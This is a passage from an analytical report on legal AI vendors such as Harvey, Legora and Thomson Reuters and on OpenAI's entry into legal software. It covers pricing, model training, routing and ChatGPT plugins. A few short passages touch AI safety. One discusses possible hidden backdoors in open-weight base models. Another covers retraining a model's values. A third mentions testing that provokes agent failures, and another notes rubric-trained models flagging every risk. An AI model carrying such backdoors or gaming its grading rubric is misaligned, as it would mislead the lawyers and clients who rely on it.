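The money from the first round soon mattered little, since it was about 0.6% of the $806 million Harvey had raised by July 2025. Early access to GPT-4 mattered far more. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins write in *Harvey's strategic evolution*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, that the founders had the model six months before ChatGPT launched. Their lead over ChatGPT's launch was probably shorter, because six months would put their access around May 2022, before the July meeting. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, and by then the law firm Allen & Overy had already announced that it was giving Harvey to its 3,500 lawyers.

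Harvey offered only OpenAI's models until May 2025, when it announced that it would add Anthropic's and Google's.

Legora's connection to OpenAI was never as close as Harvey's. Hanson (2026) recounts in *Legora* that two of the company's founders had tried to build legal software on BERT, an early Google language model, but gave up because it couldn't handle the nuance of legal text, especially outside English. They returned to the project in 2023, when GPT-3 could handle it. Their first product was a "GPT wrapper", a private alternative to ChatGPT that was better at finding things in documents. Legora's software now chooses among models for each task. Legora was a launch partner for Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August 2026, a month before OpenAI named Legora as a future user of Astra for Law.

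### Price

OpenAI sets both the price a legal AI vendor pays per token and the price a law firm pays for ChatGPT. Raising the first or cutting the second would squeeze the vendor's margins.

Vendors are more exposed to token prices than their price lists suggest, because they tend to charge per seat but pay per token. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported more than two million interactions with Legora in the six months after its firmwide launch in January 2026, or over 300,000 a month. Hanson points out that Legora's pricing depends on lawyers using it regularly, since a firm won't renew seats that sit unused. But each interaction adds to Legora's costs without raising the seat price.

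The following numbers are invented. A vendor charges $200 a month per seat and pays $60 of that for models. Then a lab offers law firms a similar product, and the vendor has to halve its price to keep its customers. Later, the vendor cuts its model costs to $20 per seat.

| Invented example, per seat per month | Price | Model cost | Left after model cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lab's offer | $200 | $60 | $140 | 70% |
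| The offer forces the price down | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| The vendor cuts its model cost | $100 | $20 | $80 | 80% |

The vendor ends up with a higher margin than it started with, but its revenue has halved and it has $60 less per seat to pay for engineers, salespeople and rent. If those costs come to $100 a seat, the vendor made $40 a seat at the start, lost $60 after the price cut, and still loses $20 at its final 80% margin. It would need 75% more seats to have as much money left after model costs as it had at the start.

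Harvey and Legora have many costs that don't fall when models get cheaper. According to Hanson, Legora had 788 employees in October 2026 and was aiming for 1,500 by the end of the year. Celebrity deals are another cost. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) reports that Harvey signed Gabriel Macht, who played the lawyer Harvey Specter in the television series *Suits*, and that Legora responded by signing Jude Law and the baseball player Aaron Judge.

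Cutting model costs from $60 to $20 is also harder than it looks. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a vendor that had used only Astra would have to move almost nine-tenths of its work to Sol, assuming both models use the same number of tokens. It could instead train its own model, as Harvey has with Tenet.

So far, changes in OpenAI's published prices have helped the vendors. November's cut of a fifth would save the vendor in the example $12 a seat. List prices are the same for every API customer, and any discounts that Harvey and Legora have negotiated are private. The forced price cut in the second row is still only a fear, though outsiders could easily miss one because Harvey doesn't publish its prices. Contrary Research repeats an unverified 2025 figure of $1,000 per user per month for Harvey. What OpenAI will charge for the legal configuration in the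 API is also unknown. If it costs nearly as much as law firms pay for the finished product, vendors will have little reason to use it.

A vendor's main protection against higher token prices is that it can switch to another lab. In the example, the lab could do the same damage by raising its model charge from $60 to $160 while the seat price stayed at $200. But Harvey and Legora can both send their work elsewhere, so OpenAI would probably lose their business. Switching labs would not protect either company against a cheap ChatGPT.

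### Early access to new models

Harvey owes much of its start to getting a model before everyone else, so its founders know better than most how useful early access is.

OpenAI has also added a feature to its own product before making it available to them. ChatGPT's paying users got deep research, which searches many sources and writes a report with citations, in February 2025. OpenAI released it through the API almost five months later, on 26 June. Harvey launched its own version the next day, and Weinberg said that Harvey would integrate it with every part of its platform, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Deep Research For Legal* (2025). OpenAI had presumably given Harvey early access to the API, since Harvey could not have built its version in a day. Harvey therefore had the feature before its other competitors, though months after ChatGPT.

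Harvey and Legora evidently had early access to GPT-6 Astra. Both published test results in the week of its release, when, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026), the model was only starting to reach ordinary API customers.

A short delay in getting the model may not have hurt a vendor much. Legora tested GPT-6 Astra on its own benchmark of complete legal tasks and found an average improvement of about 3% over the previous model, with nearly 40% on one workflow for checking financial statements (Artificial Lawyer). A vendor that received the model a month late would have been slightly behind on most work and badly behind on a few tasks. Getting GPT-4 months late hurt Harvey's early rivals far more, since OpenAI claimed the model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam.

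Direct customers clearly got the legal configuration first. Selected law firms had it at launch, while Harvey and Legora got a promise without a date, and in November OpenAI widened direct access again. This order doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to disadvantage anyone. A company testing a product for confidential work might sensibly begin with a few firms it can watch closely, and selling the index through the API means working out how to charge for it. But whatever OpenAI's reasons, the delay was the same problem for a vendor trying to close a sale in October.

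### Features kept for ChatGPT

For legal work, permanently withholding a feature would probably hurt vendors more than making them wait a few weeks for a new general model. In OpenAI's own test, the index and legal instructions added about 15 percentage points to the share of research questions passed, much more than the average 3% gain Legora got from the new model. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

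But Harvey and Legora have their own versions of much of what OpenAI held back. Legora claims comprehensive coverage of US federal law and all 50 states. It also indexes national sources such as France's highest civil court, German federal law and Sweden's court portal, and its research tool is supposed to check that a source is still valid before relying on it (Hanson). OpenAI's index has no French or Swedish sources. Legora hasn't published a score on the benchmark OpenAI used, so outsiders can't tell how its US legal research compares with OpenAI's.

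OpenAI has also publicly promised to share the legal configuration with them. Breaking that promise would embarrass OpenAI and give every other company that builds on its models, whether in law, medicine or accounting, reason to distrust it. OpenAI could keep the promise and still reserve the best parts for ChatGPT, for instance by updating its own version first. There is no evidence of that so far, and there could hardly be any until the API version exists.

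If OpenAI keeps its promise, the result will both help and hurt Harvey. OpenAI made the promise to API customers "including" Harvey and Legora, so a startup with a few million dollars might be able to rent the same legal configuration. Small companies that could never afford to build good legal search would gain the most, and Harvey and Legora would lose part of their lead over them.

### What OpenAI can learn from its customers

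When a lawyer runs a review in Legora, the lab's servers receive the client's documents and the instructions Legora wrote for the model. Those instructions show how Legora breaks a legal task into steps and what it tells the model to watch for, and they are a large part of the product. A supplier that read them could copy a competitor's work without hiring lawyers.

Since March 2023, OpenAI's stated policy has been not to train its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in. It has usually kept that data for up to 30 days to check for abuse, except for customers that qualify for zero data retention. Legora similarly promises its own customers that it does not train models on their data.

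A promise not to train on customers' data doesn't prevent OpenAI from learning about their business. OpenAI counts tokens to bill its direct API customers, so it knows roughly how much each one spends, on which models, and how fast the spending is growing. That would be enough to show that law was a market worth entering, but so would newspaper reports of Harvey's fundraising. OpenAI may see less about vendors that buy its models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

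No public evidence indicates that OpenAI used Harvey's or Legora's data to design Astra for Law. OpenAI also had easier ways to learn about legal work, since it had hired Ironclad's co-founder, Jason Boehmig, and had engineers working inside law firms. Vendors also volunteer information. By publishing its trial of GPT-6 Astra, Legora showed OpenAI which workflow its users find tedious, how it tests that workflow, and where the new model did best. In return, Legora gets publicity and perhaps a next model that is better at its customers' work. This is a reasonable trade, but the information is also useful to OpenAI as a competitor.

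### What the two companies have said

In a customer story that OpenAI published on 23 September, Harvey's president, Pereyra, said that Harvey could give GPT-6 Astra more context and get better-structured documents back. It also describes Harvey's memory panel, where lawyers record preferences such as numbered lists, colour-coded issues or a particular source to search first. The story contains no measurements, discusses only the general model, and doesn't mention Astra for Law or OpenAI's sales to law firms. Harvey's head of applied research, Niko Grupen, had earlier called GPT-6 Astra "a significant quality improvement" on complex legal tasks.

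Legora's case study is more informative, though it dates from the release of GPT-6 Astra, two weeks before the legal product. Percevale Perks, a legal engineer at Legora, describes a trial on financial-statement tie-out, which means checking every figure in a set of draft accounts against the underlying records and last year's accounts. According to the results quoted in Artificial Lawyer, Legora's agent worked through 41 documents in minutes and found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the note on revenue. It also got every check right that the previous model had, and completed about 50 more.

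Four errors are too few to prove much, because a model that caught only half of such errors would still find all four in one trial out of sixteen. The extra 50 checks are better evidence. Both companies also stood to benefit from a flattering result, and OpenAI led with the workflow that improved most, though it also reported the much smaller average in the case study.

The choice of task may reflect Legora's plans. Tie-out is more accounting than law, and the case study presents it as part of Legora's expansion into audit, tax, compliance and risk. It makes sense for Legora to have some customers who aren't lawyers if OpenAI and Anthropic are both going to sell to lawyers.

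It is harder to tell what Weinberg and Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, think of Astra for Law. Reuters' report on the launch quotes neither of them. When they spoke to Newcomer for *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI*, before OpenAI had a legal product, they talked about each other. Junestrand compared Legora to a swimmer who keeps looking down while the others lose speed by looking sideways. Weinberg, asked whether clients often weighed Harvey against Legora, replied, "And like 30 others." Newcomer thought the real competition was coming from all sides, with ChatGPT and Claude looming over both companies. Founders who depend on OpenAI for early access to its models have good reason to be polite about it in public, so their praise for GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that they are unworried by Astra for Law.

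### Landlords and component makers

In October, Norma Harris of LawFuel described OpenAI and its rivals as landlords who want their tenants' business as well as the rent. She wrote that Harvey and Legora built their companies on models they don't own, and that the arrangement "is getting awkward". The newsletter COAI had already used the same metaphor to criticize Anthropic, calling Harvey a tenant in a building it thought it was constructing. It compared the situation to McDonald's, where Ray Kroc made his fortune from the land under the restaurants.

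Roko's Basilisk, another newsletter, instead compares the labs with Intel. Computer makers put Intel's chips in their machines and advertised them with a sticker. Over time, the profit from laptops shifted to Intel, although it never made laptops.

The comparison with Intel is a poor fit for the market for models in late 2026. A supplier like Intel takes the profit by charging more for a part that its customers can't do without, but OpenAI has just cut its prices, and several rivals' models beat the general GPT-6 Astra at legal research. Harvey can also change its model far more easily than Dell could change its chip.

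Harvey risks losing customers to OpenAI, which supplies it with models. It became less dependent on OpenAI in 2025, when it added other labs' models, but other suppliers are also entering the legal market. In May 2026 Anthropic released more than 20 connectors to legal software and 12 plugins for particular areas of practice (LawSites), and Google released its own legal product in August. Using several suppliers therefore helps Harvey bargain over token prices but does not stop them from competing for its customers.

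Tremendous' *How OpenAI and Anthropic Will Crush Harvey and Legora* (2026), an April blog post, argues that the labs will win because they have more computing power, better researchers and more users. Harvey can rent OpenAI's computing power by the token, which makes the first advantage smaller. Better researchers matter a lot for training models but much less for building connectors and ethical walls. The argument about users is the strong one. Lawyers who use ChatGPT at home will want it at work, so a different tool has to be "dramatically better" to win them over, and according to the post, Harvey and Legora aren't. Some lawyers do adopt a second tool, however. Nearly 70% of the more than 700 attorneys at Crowell & Moring use Legora at least weekly.

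Others think OpenAI is mainly supplying better components to everyone. Before the launch, Activant Capital argued that the labs would sell general tools to all industries and leave specialist products to other companies. It called OpenAI's approach "closer to AWS than to Harvey" (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business). As an example, it cited the law firm Dentons, which had arranged to build its own tools on ChatGPT Enterprise.

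OpenAI's September launch weakened that argument. With a legal sales team, a head of legal products and engineers at Sullivan & Cromwell, OpenAI is no longer purely horizontal. But much of what it launched was still building blocks, including the promised API version and the plugins that other companies built. Hanson's profile also lists Dentons as a Legora client, so at least one large firm has signed up for both OpenAI's building blocks and a specialist's finished product.

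Boehmig made a similar point when he joined OpenAI in June, writing that it would be a mistake to believe any one player, even a frontier lab, could do it alone (LawSites). He had good reason to reassure the vendors whose cooperation he needed, but OpenAI did then rely on partners for most of its plugins.

Roberts and Wilkins, writing in April, make the best case for Harvey. They reject the idea that it is an overvalued wrapper, because it invested early in security, administrators' controls and keeping clients' matters separate, all of which law firms require before they adopt a product. They quote Marc Andrusko of the venture firm a16z, an investor in Harvey, saying that "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." They also admit that they have never used the product and don't know whether specialist legal AI can hold its position as the AI labs enter the market. Since April, OpenAI has started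 working on the same problems with Latham & Watkins and is now trying to close Harvey's lead in governance.

One camp is mostly describing a vendor's costs, and the other its revenue. Better and cheaper models reduce what Harvey and Legora spend, while a rival product from the same lab reduces what they can charge. In the invented example, the vendor spent $60 a seat on models, so even free models could save it only $60. If competition from the labs lowers the price of a seat by more than that, better models can make up the difference only if they also lead firms to buy more seats.

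## Legal companies that train their own models

A legal AI vendor can depend less on any one lab by sending each task to the cheapest model that does it adequately, or by taking an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and training it further on legal work. Harvey does both, and Thomson Reuters launched a model of its own in August 2026. Both companies began this work well before OpenAI launched Astra for Law, so their models can't be a reaction to it, though they may have prepared the companies for OpenAI's entry into the legal market.

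### Harvey's 2024 case-law model

Harvey first tried training its own model in 2024, with OpenAI's help. It wanted lawyers to paste in a client's question and get back a full answer that cited the relevant cases. According to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*, the company had already tried fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the public API and connecting a model to a searchable store of cases. Weinberg said that in case-law research, "you're finding ammo for your argument". He found that search could answer simple questions about unfamiliar areas of law, which was little use to most attorneys.

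The two companies then trained a version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of extra data, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to all US case law. Attorneys at ten of the largest law firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses but didn't give the original rate. Weinberg said the lawyers usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete, so length may partly explain their preference.

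In August 2024 Harvey published the first results from BigLaw Bench, a test it built from time entries, lawyers' short records of the work they bill. Each task has a rubric that awards points for required content and deducts them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. An answer that earns 16 of 20 points and loses 2 for an invented source scores 70%. Harvey reported that its own assistant models scored 74%, while the general models completed somewhat more than half of a lawyer's finished work.

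That lead lasted less than a year. In May 2025 Harvey (2025) announced that seven models, three of them from OpenAI's rivals, now beat the original Harvey system on BigLaw Bench. Sacra's financial analysis, *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025), concluded that general models had turned legal reasoning into a commodity and that Harvey had to stop selling itself on a special legal model. That is mostly right, but Harvey had run the seven models inside its own software and optimised them for it, so some of the improvement came from the software. By February 2026 general models scored well without it. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that base models scored 60% in the GPT-4o generation and 90% in the GPT-5 generation.

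Harvey's extra training applied only to GPT-4, so its model didn't improve when OpenAI and its rivals released models that reasoned better. Harvey couldn't repeat the training without OpenAI, which keeps its weights private. Knowing a lot of cases was also of limited help on BigLaw Bench, because case-law research made up only 8.5% of the litigation tasks. Harvey's results list its assistant models but not the case-law model, so outsiders don't know exactly how far the case-law model fell behind. According to Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*, Harvey decided to tune other companies' models instead of building its own. Harvey reversed that decision within about a year.

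### Sending each task to a suitable model

In the meantime Harvey relied on routing, in which software chooses a model for each request. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) describes how this worked in March. Harvey favoured Claude Opus 4.6 for long legal analysis and GPT-5.2 for well-sourced long documents. It used smaller, faster models such as Gemini 3 Flash for bulk work in Vault. If one lab's service fails, Harvey can move the work to another lab's, and a firm's administrators can switch off a provider they don't trust.

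The possible savings are large. In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a model receives a file of client documents and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. It completes a task only if the work meets every criterion in a rubric. The tasks Harvey trains on, which share LAB's design, average about 50 criteria each. On the leaderboard that Vals AI (2026) published on 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and a cheap model called Mercury 3 each completed 5.00% of the tasks. Fable cost $19.37 per task and Mercury cost 19 cents. The leaderboard's scores are multiples of 1/240, so each model apparently completed 12 of 240 tasks. That is too few to call the models equally good, but a vendor would still want a strong reason to pay about a hundred times as much for Fable.

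A router has to judge how hard a question is before any model answers it. In the review of 200 supply contracts, "Does a merger count as an assignment?" looks like the other questions in the grid, and a weak model would answer it just as confidently. Mistakes also compound when one model's output feeds the next. In Harvey's example, if each of three steps does 80% of its work properly, only about half the work gets done (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

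Routing makes any single lab easier to replace, but the vendor still rents from the labs as a group.

### How to turn open weights into a legal model

A legal AI vendor that wants to stop paying for access to another company's model starts with a model that another developer has published, because training one from scratch would cost far more. The base model must be strong and have a licence that allows commercial use. Further legal training may not make up for a poor choice of base model, and the vendor can't inspect the data the original developer used.

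A company that trains its own model also needs its own legal data. Real client files would be the best material, but they are confidential. Harvey used none for its model. Instead, it hired lawyers, some through the data companies Mercor and Snorkel, to invent disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. Thomson Reuters has promised not to train on customers' data without explicit consent, but it can use its own archive.

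Training a model on legal data, even good data, can make it worse at other tasks, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found the loss was mainly in the ability to follow instructions. This matters to lawyers because a memo that gets the law right but ignores the client's instructions has to be redone. Developers limit the loss by mixing general material into the training data and checking for lost skills during training.

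The model also needs its answers graded. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a program, but law has no automatic verifier, as *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project on training a small model for LAB, points out. So lawyers write rubrics, and a second AI model applies them thousands of times. Kardos-Nyheim, who led the startup that became Thomson Reuters' research team, says lawyers agree poorly on grades. When three legal experts scored the same answers out of ten for one benchmark, their scores deviated by nearly two points on average. If a company averages such scores, it teaches the model a compromise standard that no individual lawyer holds.

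Rubrics can also teach a model to list every conceivable risk, because each one might earn a point. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, which lawyers negotiate hard in most commercial agreements but is almost never the main issue in a non-disclosure agreement. A model that flags it there as urgently as the exceptions to confidentiality wastes the lawyer's time, even though it has identified a legal issue.

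After training a model, a legal company has to test and host it. The company often writes the test itself, and the software around the model can change the score as much as the training does. According to The Next Web, owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one. This is true if the company rents its servers by the month. If those servers sit idle half the time, each answer costs twice as much as it would if they were always in use.

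### Tenet

Harvey introduced its model, Tenet, on 20 August 2026 as a "research preview". Tenet was part of a research programme that had begun six months earlier, about four months before OpenAI hired Boehmig. Harvey and Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts models for others, built Tenet on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

Harvey trained a Moonshot model by trial and error on about 1,750 mock client matters. Each came with a short instruction of the kind a partner might send, a folder of documents and a rubric. At every training step, the model made eight attempts at each of eight tasks, and another Moonshot model marked them. The mark combined the share of criteria met with the number of underlying legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect result. If seven attempts at a memo meet 40 of 50 criteria and the eighth meets 46, the training makes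 the model more likely to do what it did in the eighth. If all eight get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that task. If they nearly tie, the differences may come from the marking, so Harvey ran the marking again in those cases.

Harvey left Kimi K3's original parameters unchanged and trained a set of corrections to add to them, using a method called low-rank adaptation. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters, for example, the method trains one table of 10,000 by 64 and another of 64 by 10,000, then adds their product to the original. The two smaller tables contain 1.28 million numbers, about 1.3% of the 100 million in the original.

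Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. It did not give a price, but at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $860,000, not including the lawyers' time.

Fireworks' *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* compares the result with the untrained base:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks completed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
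| LAB Contracts, tasks completed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench (contract negotiation) | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 |

The LAB result is the best evidence that the training worked. With 240 test tasks, a gain of 8.9 points is unlikely to be luck, and the cost of each completed task fell from about $52 to $30. But the work itself may have improved only slightly. If every task had 50 criteria and the model met each one independently, a success rate of about 95.6% per criterion would complete 10.8% of tasks, and about 96.8% would complete 19.7%. On those assumptions, Tenet meets a little over half a criterion more per task on average. That can still matter to a lawyer if the extra criterion concerns a clause that could make the deal fail.

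The other gains are weaker. LAB Contracts has only 50 test tasks, so a 2-point gain is one more completed task. In the APEX test, Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools, but compared it with a published Kimi K3 score from a different harness. Harvey discloses that plain Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so only 6.5 points of the 15-point gain came from the training and the rest came from the harness.

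Harvey got stronger results from training models for narrow jobs. Harvey and Applied Compute trained another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to fill in review grids like the one for the 200 contracts. The trained model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. In reviews of a whole data room, which can run to 80 million tokens, no existing combination of model and harness met more than 43.8% of the criteria. A harness that let GLM-5.2 delegate parts of the review to other agents raised this to 46.1%, and training the model to delegate more raised it to 60.1%.

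Harvey described moving the research into its product as the next step, so The Next Web was premature in writing that the company "has stopped renting the thing its business depends on". Harvey also kept using OpenAI's models, and Grupen was praising GPT-6 Astra two weeks later (OpenAI). Tenet gives Harvey another model to route work to and may help it negotiate better prices.

### The purchase of Guardrails AI

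On 9 September, eight days before the launch of Astra for Law, Harvey announced that it had bought Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company that makes software for testing and restraining AI agents. Harvey (2026) said its agents now work for hours or days across a firm's matters, so errors must be caught before delivery. Weinberg said every firm asks "how do you know what it will do?" before it lets an agent near client work. One of Guardrails' products, Snowglobe, simulates users who try to provoke failures before real users run into them.

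Harvey's announcement doesn't mention Tenet, and this kind of testing is useful whichever model a company uses. But labs normally test their models before selling them, and a company that retrains one has to repeat some of that testing.

### Thomson

Thomson Reuters changed its base model much more thoroughly than Harvey did. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and adjusted all 397 billion parameters. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first altered the model's values, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon. Thomson Reuters then trained Snowdon on 200 billion tokens, which it and its partner DatologyAI selected from a pool of 19 trillion. According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, roughly a third of the training data was the company's own documents and other proprietary material, a third was synthetic examples of professional tasks, and a third was general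 material to keep the model from losing abilities it already had. Finally, Thomson Reuters trained the model on experts' preferences and gave it practice with research tools such as Westlaw.

Thomson Reuters (2026) put its investment in the Thomson model at $40 million when it launched the model on 24 August. The technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the total. Most of the rest paid for research, engineering and experiments that the company can use again. The work took about two years (Gillin, 2026, *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*), though the team needed only three months after it began experimenting with Qwen3.5.

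Chen and colleagues tested Thomson against its base and a range of other models. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| LAB | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
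| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

(The LAB scores here evidently count individual criteria, so they aren't comparable with Tenet's 19.7% of completed tasks.)

The training clearly improved Qwen3.5 at legal work, and among these tests only coding got noticeably worse. But GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, came within 0.3 points of Thomson on the legal average without Thomson Reuters' training. The same training might well have made GLM-5.2 better than Thomson, but GLM-5.2 was released in June, probably too late for Thomson Reuters to start over with it.

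*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) reported that the company's model, Thomson, was ahead of GPT-5.5, but in the published table GPT-5.5 had its reasoning mode off, while Thomson had extra computing time to work on its answers. In another test, of 53 legal research questions, Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality, the share of its claims that the cited sources supported. Two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. The test fairly compares what a customer could buy, but it can't show that Thomson is the better model, because Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, which Thomson Reuters publishes, and the other two had only the open web. A company researcher told Gillin that Thomson was broadly competitive when all the models had only the web.

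The little independent evidence available favours Thomson. Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University, asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude difficult questions from his corporate tax class. All three answered correctly, but he preferred Thomson's answers, partly because they linked to treatises.

Thomson Reuters has used its Thomson model cautiously. The model is the default for Tabular Analysis, the contract-review grid in CoCounsel Legal, but administrators can choose another, and CoCounsel uses other companies' models for work they do better. Like Harvey, Thomson Reuters seems to have found its own training most useful for high-volume review, where small savings per document add up.

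### Whether general models will overtake them again

Harvey's 2024 model is the obvious precedent. Chen and colleagues report that their training took a base model roughly as good as the best models of November 2025 and made it better than several models released up to June 2026, a gain of up to seven months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten days after Thomson's launch. If legal training gives a gain of about seven months, a company has to repeat it at least every seven months to keep up.

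Kardos-Nyheim replies that better open-weight models help Thomson too, because his team can switch to a new base model. This is convincing as long as companies keep publishing strong models. He also argues that general capability was always going to become abundant, while answers a lawyer can check would stay scarce. His prediction of scarcity is more doubtful, because OpenAI and its rivals are also working on citations.

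Results on LAB are somewhat encouraging for the vendors. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra completed 8.6% of LAB tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 7.2%, so newer general models have not dominated LAB as they did BigLaw Bench. But scores for the same model can vary widely between evaluators. Moonshot's Kimi site reports that plain Kimi K3 completed 26.7% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's harness, against 10.8% on Vals AI's leaderboard. That difference of about 16 percentage points is larger than Tenet's total gain from two months of training.

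The vendors' cost advantage is probably safer than their quality advantage. A trained model that fills in a grid at a tenth of the price remains useful after a lab releases a more capable one, at least until the labs' small models match its price and accuracy. But lower costs don't protect a vendor's prices. In the earlier invented example, cheaper models saved $40 a seat, while competition cut the price by $100.

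### Client unease about Chinese models

Tenet and Thomson are both built on Chinese models. Harvey named Kimi K3 as Tenet's base model but didn't discuss Kimi's origin. Thomson Reuters' launch announcement mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation", but Hron told Business Insider that this meant Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

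Vendors can run Chinese open-weight models on American or European servers, so client documents need not go to China. The weights themselves are a harder problem. Willison wrote on his blog in 2025 that the developers keep their training data secret, so nobody can conclusively rule out hidden behaviour, such as backdoors in the code a model writes. AI Engineer (2026) reports that customers' geopolitical concerns helped push Arcee, a company that had adapted open models for businesses, into training its own 400-billion-parameter model. Those customers were businesses in general, but law firms with defence or government clients are probably at least as concerned.

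Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general model takes over the provider's duties only if the change is significant. The rough threshold is about a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Next Web argues that Tenet must fall far below this, so a European law firm would depend on documentation from Moonshot. Kimi K3's licence also requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell the model as a service and have revenue above $20 million in any 12-month period. Harvey's revenue is many times that. If the clause applies to Harvey, the company is still subject to a supplier's terms, though from a different supplier.

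Thomson Reuters addresses the concern about values by retraining the model. The Imperial team found patterns inside the model that accompanied unwanted behaviour, weakened them, and then trained the model to prefer answers that followed a public written constitution (Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*). On the company's test of political neutrality, Qwen3.5 scored 51.5%, Snowdon 85.3% and Thomson 97.3%. The change lowered the LAB score from Qwen's 70.6% to Snowdon's 56.3%, before later training raised it to 85.7%. Hidden behaviour may also remain, because testing can find only the behaviours that somebody thought to test for.

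Harvey's Grupen promised before Tenet that administrators could disable a provider, and the same control would let customers who are worried about Tenet avoid it. A different base model would address the concern more fully, and Thomson Reuters may use one called Inkling Large for a later version of Thomson.

### The cost of doing it again

Each new base model makes part of the earlier work obsolete. Tenet's corrections work only with Kimi K3, but the mock client files, rubrics, tests and knowledge of how to run the training carry over. Harvey has already trained Kimi K3 for Tenet, GLM-5.2 for review grids and diligence, and a small Qwen model to remember a firm's past work. It published four posts on training between late June and early September, so it is treating training as ongoing work.

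Chen and colleagues suggest that a company could build each generation on its own previous model, gradually moving away from the original base model. This would save some retraining, but the company would miss any improvements Alibaba or Moonshot had made in the meantime. Kardos-Nyheim writes that his team has changed Thomson's root model "many times", so in practice the team has preferred to start again from a better model.

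The computing for this is cheap for a large company. Two final training runs a year would cost $900,000 at Thomson's price. Staff would cost far more, because Thomson's technical team had up to 36 engineers and scientists. At an assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $14.4 million a year, excluding any lawyers paid to write rubrics.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey founder Pereyra now argues that open-weight models have made post-training worth it for the first time, even though Harvey promoted a custom legal model in 2024. He may well be right for Harvey, but a startup like August, with $7 million in funding, could not have paid a fifth of Thomson's cost.

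## Plugins that put other vendors inside ChatGPT

A startup that can't afford to train its own model can still build a plugin. Harvey and Legora use the API to put OpenAI's model inside their own products. With a plugin, lawyers instead work in ChatGPT while the vendor's software runs in the background. The vendor keeps its records and subscription fees, but lawyers may stop working in its interface, and it would then lose the chance to sell them its own AI assistant.

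### How a plugin answers a request

Suppose a law firm keeps its files in iManage, and a lawyer there is reviewing a supply agreement that the client has amended twice. The firm needs a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription as well as iManage, and it has to enable the iManage plugin. The lawyer can then ask ChatGPT for the latest agreement, the amendments and any emails about its price cap. Users can call a plugin by typing @ and its name, as in the sample requests on *Docusign*, OpenAI's page about the e-signature company's plugin.

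ChatGPT turns the request into a search and sends it to iManage, which returns only documents this lawyer may open. If an ethical wall separates the lawyer from another client's dealings with the same supplier, the search leaves out those files. ChatGPT reads the agreement and the amendments, and reports that the second amendment raised the cap. When the lawyer asks for a memo, ChatGPT writes it and files it under the right matter in iManage. If ChatGPT saves a revised agreement, iManage stores it as a new version and keeps the original. Legal Futures' *iManage to deliver governed AI-powered knowledge work in ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), a press release from iManage, lists these functions and gives a similar example.

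iManage's permissions decide which documents ChatGPT can fetch, but they have less control over the text afterwards. ChatGPT has to receive a passage to answer from it, so some client information ends up in a conversation on OpenAI's servers. If the lawyer pastes the answer into a message to a colleague on the wrong side of the ethical wall, iManage can't prevent it.

Relativity and Ironclad connect to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. Anthropic published it in 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the next year. Each vendor runs a server that gives the AI system a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. A contract search tool might take a company name and a date range. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server returns the result.

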